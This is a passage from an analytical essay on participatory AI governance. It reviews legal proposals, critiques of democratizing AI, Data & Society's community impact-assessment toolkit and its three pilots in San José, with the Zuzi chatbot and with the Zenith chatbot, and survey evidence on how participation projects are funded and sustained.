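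Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views, and it acknowledged that such a heavily automated process might lack legitimacy. The participants had more influence than most people who rate a model's outputs, because some of their preferences changed the written rules. But the company picked the prompts and made the final decision on every change, which is broadly consistent with the idea of a participatory ceiling.

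### Participation with teeth

In *Beyond Participatory AI* (October 2024), Maas and Moreno Inglés see the company's final say as the central problem. They argue that participation doesn't amount to power unless the law backs it and the ownership of AI changes. They cite neither of the two papers that Young co-wrote.

The argument about law uses an idea from political philosophy, that it is wrong for one person to be subject to another's arbitrary will. A benevolent dictator may treat people well, but those people have no guarantee that this will continue. Maas and Moreno Inglés see a milder version of this relationship when a developer consults the public voluntarily. The developer can stop inviting people at any time, or use only the suggestions it likes. This objection would apply even to a company that had accepted every recommendation so far.

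They find the European Union's AI Act too weak on this point, because one of its recitals says only that those who deploy high-risk systems "could involve relevant stakeholders" in an impact assessment. They want the law to require an independent person or body, trained in this work, to take part in the design process and advise on whom to include. They don't want it to list the groups that developers must consult, since even two hospitals in the same country may need different ones. Developers would have to disclose what participants said and how their input was used. Participants could contest the result, and the independent party could check it.

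This proposal is more definite than most in the field, but its enforcement is fairly weak. Maas and Moreno Inglés want the independent party to make sure that developers consider what people say. They don't give it the power to block a system, although they think stakeholders would need to be able to refuse a system to have real control.

They argue that developers have power over everyone else largely because a few companies own the computing capacity and other assets that AI requires. They suggest exploring alternatives, including cooperatives and public ownership at the smallest workable level, from local to global, but acknowledge that nobody has a clear roadmap. Common ownership would remove the conflict with shareholders, but the problem of universality would remain. A cooperative with a hundred million members would still have to agree on default behaviour for its chatbot, and a small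 community would have a very small share of the votes. Ownership seems more promising at the subfloor, where patient organisations could control a transcription model they had tuned themselves.

All this assumes that participation is worth the resources it takes. Himmelreich (2022) had disputed that in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, two years before the April paper. Himmelreich opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, partly because it would duplicate existing institutions and use so many resources that it would create injustices of its own. As Maas and Moreno Inglés present the argument, participation is slow and expensive and may produce worse decisions, so it needs a strong justification. Coercive power or pervasive effects on people's lives could provide one, but Himmelreich thinks AI adds neither, because courts coerce people with or without software and the pervasive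 effects come from the underlying structures of society.

Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that the costs are high, and they want representative groups, not everybody, to take part. They answer that AI does coerce people in a broad sense, because hospitals, banks and courts use it and nobody in a modern society can avoid all of them. They also deny that anyone can separate the software's effects from society's, since developers build values into a system, for instance when they define what counts as fair.

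Their second point is more convincing. Landlords turned people away long before tenant-screening software existed, but a flaw in one company's scoring rule can now exclude the same person in 200 cities. The point about coercion would also justify public participation in designing the electricity grid and the payments system, since people can't avoid those either. Yet governments mostly oversee them through regulators, without asking customers to help design them. This is close to Himmelreich's recommendation to make the administrative side of government more democratic. The reply also barely addresses the worry about injustice, although paying participants, as Sloane and colleagues propose, would help.

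Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) continue the dispute in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, which rejects eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions. Himmelreich and these two critics may be closer on practical matters, though, than in their arguments. A legally required independent body that checks how companies treat the people they consult would be part of public administration, and Himmelreich could support it as long as it did its job well and didn't cost too much.

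## Attempts to put the argument into practice, and its reception

### Whom to ask first

In February 2025 about 250 people met in Paris for a symposium on participatory AI, a few days before the AI Action Summit. In an essay on the symposium, Young advised developers to start with the people a system is most likely to harm because of their identity, profession or economic position. Young conceded that these people don't represent everyone, but expected their input to produce specific changes that would protect everyone else too.

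Data & Society's *Start Here*, a guide from the lab that Young directs, illustrates the idea with kerb ramps. People in wheelchairs are the first to notice when a kerb has no ramp, and adding one also helps parents with pushchairs, cyclists and delivery workers.

The example works because almost nobody loses from a ramp, but many AI systems affect people whose interests conflict. If a city uses cameras to report vans that people sleep in, the people in the vans will want the reporting to stop, and some neighbours will want it to continue. Asking the van dwellers first is a good way to learn about the harm, but it doesn't settle whose wishes should prevail.

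A deliberative democrat would reply that affected groups can't speak for everyone. Davies and Tennison (2025), in *The Participatory Turn*, don't respond to Young, but they come closer to this view. They argue that AI shouldn't reshape public services and workplaces without a legitimate mandate. Their organisation, Connected by Data, ran a People's Panel alongside the UK's 2023 AI safety summit. Eleven randomly selected members of the public learned about AI governance and proposed actions. Random selection is fairer than letting any one group speak for the public, but a panel of 11 may well include none of the people at greatest risk. Affected groups are probably better at finding out what could go wrong, while random panels are probably better at choosing between groups that disagree.

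The same distinction applies to Young's complaint that the Meta and Stanford forums were abstract and diluted the views of people with more at stake. Whether chatbots should offer romantic relationships is partly a question about general rules, and the wider public can reasonably claim a say in those. The complaint is stronger if a company holds a forum instead of talking to people who have already been harmed.

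Young also repeated that the tensions are "not irresoluble", but gave a different reason. In the essay, Young points to the value of community input for innovation and, unlike the April paper, doesn't mention investment. Davies and Tennison are closer to the paper, since they think a tiny fraction of AI development budgets would buy public input "at speed and at scale". They don't estimate the cost, but they mention that volunteers ran the Paris symposium, which attracted over 120 submissions, on less than $5,000.

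### The assessment toolkit

In October 2025, after 18 months of pilots, Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab released a toolkit for community-based algorithmic impact assessments. It is mainly for city employees who are considering an AI system and have no large technical team, though companies and non-profits can use it too. The current version has these steps:

1. Staff identify the groups that the system may affect and contact community organisations that work with them.
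2. Each group attends a 90-minute introduction to AI.
3. In another session, staff briefly present the proposed system and spend an hour discussing people's hopes, expectations and concerns.
4. Staff use a template to draw findings from the discussions.
5. They write a report, which the lab recommends publishing and sharing with the participants.

The process helps people raise questions, identify risks and come up with alternative ideas, but it doesn't measure a system's effects. The lab recommends starting while an agency is still deciding what problem to solve. Its starter guide also covers later stages, the last of which is a "PR Emergency" that the lab hopes agencies won't reach.

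Data & Society made the 2026 edition of its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies. This edition adds the analysis template and lists what an agency needs for the sessions, including an accessible room, interpreters, gift cards, childcare and a payment to each community organisation.

The toolkit provides slides, scripts and consent forms, some in Spanish. As in the tenant-screening example, each agency still has to cover the local costs.

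### Three pilots

The lab's first pilot was in San José, California, where the city council had told staff to test whether object-detection software could automate enforcement of a 72-hour parking rule. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle, and companies used the images to train software to detect potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people might be living in.

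The lab and the city's digital privacy office held sessions in Spanish and Vietnamese with two community organisations, and the city separately contacted groups representing homeless people. Young and Kneese (2025) report in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that many residents feared the city would use the system to penalise people instead of helping them find housing. Some also asked whether the city was doing enough about rising rents.

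While the assessment was under way, *The Guardian* ran a front-page article about the pilot. After a public outcry, the city dropped lived-in vehicles and encampments from its goals and turned to road safety, which residents had raised as a priority during the assessment. Young and Kneese think the article did more than the assessment to make the city respond. In *Gear Shift*, a brief published four months earlier, Young, Fox and colleagues (2025) had instead credited residents' feedback with "a key role" in narrowing the scope.

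Both accounts could be right. The assessment gave the city a more acceptable purpose for the software, and the article gave it a strong reason to change. One case can't show whether the assessment would have been enough by itself.

It is also unclear how much the city changed its approach. In September 2025 a local television report, Dorsey's *San Jose pilot program using AI to detect roadway obstructions*, still listed lived-in vehicles among the programme's targets. The City of San José's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot* page lists "abandoned vehicles" instead. The reporter may have relied on an old description, but a camera system could easily misclassify an occupied van as abandoned.

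Young and Kneese recommend that future assessors report directly to senior officials, publish early findings and work with journalists. City staff told them that earlier publication could have addressed some of the concerns in the article. They acknowledge that an agency may not want a partner who briefs the press, and that assessors often need a close partnership with an agency to see a system before launch.

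The second pilot concerned Zuzi, a chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence in South Africa. Kwanele, a non-profit now called Gender Rights in Tech, built it because staff couldn't give every survivor individual help, especially after hours. The chatbot uses a fine-tuned version of GPT-4. According to Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025), 27 people took part, including eight social workers and service providers, seven AI researchers and students, and six survivors. In two two-hour workshops, they imagined how a fictional survivor called "T" might use the chatbot, then tested it with their own scenarios.

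They found problems that a technical audit could easily miss. An abuser might monitor the survivor's phone. The chatbot, Zuzi, told users not to share personal details, then asked for their location. Participants found the advice to "talk to someone you trust" condescending, because a survivor may have nobody to turn to. One person said the chatbot's questions resembled a police interrogation, while others found its tone comforting. Some doubted whether AI was the right tool for this work.

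Kwanele promised modest improvements, such as more readable answers and better definitions of abuse and consent, but made no formal changes during the assessment. The team thought the developers mainly wanted to improve the model's performance and may not have been ready for deeper questions about using a chatbot. The team also admitted that rural survivors and children were missing from the assessment, although many scenarios involved children. Zuzi is a specific local use of AI, and Suresh and colleagues expected participation to be easier at that layer. The modest result suggests that a deployer's priorities and lack of resources can limit participation there too.

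The third pilot tested Zenith, a commercial chatbot that offered tarot readings, astrology and advice on relationships and stress. Data & Society's *Pilot 3 Case Report* (2025) describes how 28 undergraduates at a private university in San Francisco probed it for weaknesses. They worried about emotional dependency, the privacy of their conversations and how the chatbot would respond to someone at risk of self-harm. Even so, they often felt more comfortable confiding in it than in a stranger.

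The company treated the exercise mainly as user testing. It kept refining the chatbot's personalities and planned to let users unlock new ones over time so that they would keep using it. But the product manager found the lab's written findings useful as "leverage in internal discussions", after colleagues had dismissed common-sense safeguards.

This pilot didn't follow Young's advice very closely. The lab chose the students because they resembled Zenith's target users, which made the students closer to a calculable public than to a self-identified one. The parent company also sells consultations with human psychics, who could lose work to the chatbot. The case report acknowledges that the assessment didn't address this risk.

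All three pilots produced useful criticism, but only San José made a substantial change, and it did so after a front-page article. Data & Society concludes that assessments have influence when backed by outside pressure, such as press coverage or a legal requirement, and otherwise risk "sliding into symbolism". Three cases are too few to establish this, but they fit it well. Better templates wouldn't have helped much in the Zenith pilot, because the company already had the students' concerns in writing.

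### Asking before the government buys

*Gear Shift*, a brief that grew out of a two-day workshop in New York in October 2024, addresses part of this problem by arguing that governments should seek community input before they start buying a system. They usually wait until the end of the process, when it is too late to change much.

Its main example is a type of app that checks whether home care workers in the US are with their clients. The developers apparently assumed that care happens entirely inside the home, so the app can flag a trip to the grocery store as an exception, which often delays or reduces the worker's pay. State agencies sought feedback too late to fix this.

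The example also shows a limit to the advice. Disability organisations and unions were well informed and had already warned federal and state agencies, without being asked, that the apps would cause serious harm, but federal guidance failed to address their concerns. An earlier meeting would have helped them only if the agencies had been willing, or legally obliged, to act on what they heard.

The brief's best example of participation infrastructure is an annual programme, unrelated to AI, in which New York's Civic Engagement Commission has residents help decide how to spend public money. Every autumn, between 9,000 and 12,000 people attend 400 to 500 workshops in 12 languages and produce 2,000 to 4,000 ideas. Borough assemblies and a public vote follow. The programme has an office to run it, community partners and a budget.

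The toolkit and the brief provide only a small part of what the April paper called for. They offer tools and advice, which the GovAI Coalition could help spread among agencies, but no lasting funding or staff, and no rules that require an answer. An agency can also skip any step it finds inconvenient, although the toolkit suggests that staff ask "why not?" before cutting one.

Oscar Romero, a co-author of *Gear Shift* and the commission's chief information officer, defends modest efforts, saying "the bar is low" and even a phone call is better than nothing. This is sensible advice for an agency that currently asks nobody, but it carries the risk Delgado and colleagues identified, that a token exercise crowds out a more serious one. Whether the toolkit becomes infrastructure probably depends on whether agencies budget for the sessions and run them routinely.

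### Who has taken up the argument

Researchers outside Data & Society have used the April paper's framework. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, whose Scandinavian approach to participatory AI included the literature classrooms, restate the three tensions as the points where participatory and commercial AI diverge. They also repeat the call for investment in infrastructure comparable to the investment that let commercial AI scale. They don't test either claim, so their work is evidence that the framework is influential more than that it is correct.

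Their main addition is a framework that applies five principles of participatory design to four design challenges that AI poses. They illustrate it with case studies from schools, creative work, online knowledge, agriculture and manufacturing. The guidance is useful but consists mostly of methods, and the April paper's complaint was that methods lacked funding and institutional support.

Elmqvist and colleagues are also more pessimistic than the April paper about the largest models. They say no community-based process can realistically overcome the barriers of capital and scale to taking part in training foundation models, so they work mainly on systems built on top of those models. But they cite a project by Nekoto and colleagues that may be the best counterexample to the idea that participation has to stay small. It produced machine translation for over 30 African languages, with contributors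 who needed no formal training. However, those contributors were building systems for their own languages, which is easier to organise than giving people a say over a chatbot that someone else built.

In an essay for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, Bondre attributes the conflict between participation and scale to Suresh and colleagues and doesn't cite the April paper. Young co-wrote both papers, so the matter of credit is minor, but the choice of source affects the essay's message. Bondre writes that communities find it "practically impossible" to shape universal foundation models, but doesn't mention that Young and colleagues considered the wider tensions contingent.

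Bondre also points out that a participatory project can hardly conclude that nobody should build the system when its funding, incentives and deadlines all depend on delivering a technical solution. In a Danish project on job placement, data scientists started from the idea of profiling individuals, while caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions within the organisation. A fund for participatory AI would push participants towards saying yes unless it also paid for projects that end in a refusal.

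The law offers limited support so far. Data & Society says that impact assessments before deployment are becoming a requirement in many jurisdictions, but an agency can assess a system without asking the people it affects. *To be truly participative*, the essay on the OECD's AI blog, says that the EU AI Act requires stakeholder involvement. Bondre, citing research by Ullstein and others, reports that the Act's key provisions on risk management and rights impact assessments do not explicitly require participation. Bondre's account is more consistent with the weak recital that Maas and Moreno Inglés criticised.

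### Evidence from existing projects

For *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) interviewed five researchers and reviewed how 37 AI projects recruited participants. They found signs that projects struggle to find money and partners, and that they often end when the researchers leave. Both problems would be expected if participation stays small because it lacks infrastructure.

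The projects mostly recruited a system's intended users or people who created data for it, often through existing organisations. All five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks. One described a colleague who emailed dozens of local non-profits but got no collaborations. Interviewees had trouble paying community partners and finding money for maintenance. Three said that tools they had made for non-profits fell out of use after the handover, either because the researchers had moved on or because the non-profit had changed how it collected data.

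Five interviews, with people the authors already knew of, can't show how common these problems are, but they do suggest which kinds of investment might help. One interviewee described senior researchers who maintain long-term relationships with non-profits and match them with students, so new projects don't have to start with cold emails. Money could support more arrangements like this, but it can't create trust quickly. Another interviewee pointed out that researchers always work "in the wake" of whatever their university has done to a community.

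Rashid Mushkani's atlas, *Voices in the Loop*, is broader, with 131 projects. Four countries account for 54% of them: the United States (35), the United Kingdom (16), Canada (13) and Kenya (7). This is roughly what one would expect if participation follows money and institutions, but it is weak evidence, because Mushkani searched mainly in English and German and warns that the atlas is not a census. Projects with communications staff or a duty to report to funders are also easier to find.

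The atlas also records the stages at which people took part. A project can count towards several stages.

| Stage | Projects (of 131) | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

The figure for problem formulation looks surprisingly high compared with the 8 in 80 that Delgado and colleagues found. Much of the difference probably comes from how the cases were selected. Mushkani concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian projects and excluded those without a documented way for participants to influence decisions, whereas Delgado and colleagues reviewed academic papers about designing AI systems. The atlas therefore shows that early participation is feasible in many settings, but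 gives little evidence of how often AI developers attempt it.

In both collections, participants rarely shape the model itself. This fits the idea of a participatory ceiling, though most projects in the atlas may have had no model of their own to train.

The atlas is less informative about whether participation lasts. It lists 79 projects as active, but 96 of the 131 began in 2021 or later, and only 29 have a recorded end date. *To be truly participative* argues that the field is weakest after deployment. AI systems keep changing as developers update models and add data, so people who helped to design one can lose their influence within a few updates. The essay distinguishes methods, which involve people in design, from infrastructure, which lets them exercise authority after deployment. The Data & Society toolkit is a method by this definition.

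The essay describes early experiments with the kind of infrastructure it proposes. In Malawi, a team from New York University and local partners are developing a voice-based system for reporting crises, and they intend community councils to oversee its data, model updates and deployment. The essay acknowledges that this oversight is slow, which is a problem for a system meant for emergencies, and that nobody yet knows how to sustain the funding. It recommends treating governance as an operating cost from the start, since it does not count a system as successful if it works for two years and collapses when the grant runs out.

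In Malawi, the travel, translation and payments for governance meetings cost more than a typical AI development budget. Davies and Tennison claim that a tiny fraction of such budgets would be enough, but they were thinking of the AI industry as a whole. A few hundred meetings would cost a large AI company very little relative to its revenue, while a small humanitarian project may be unable to afford a dozen. The projects most willing to share power may therefore be the least able to pay for it without outside funding.
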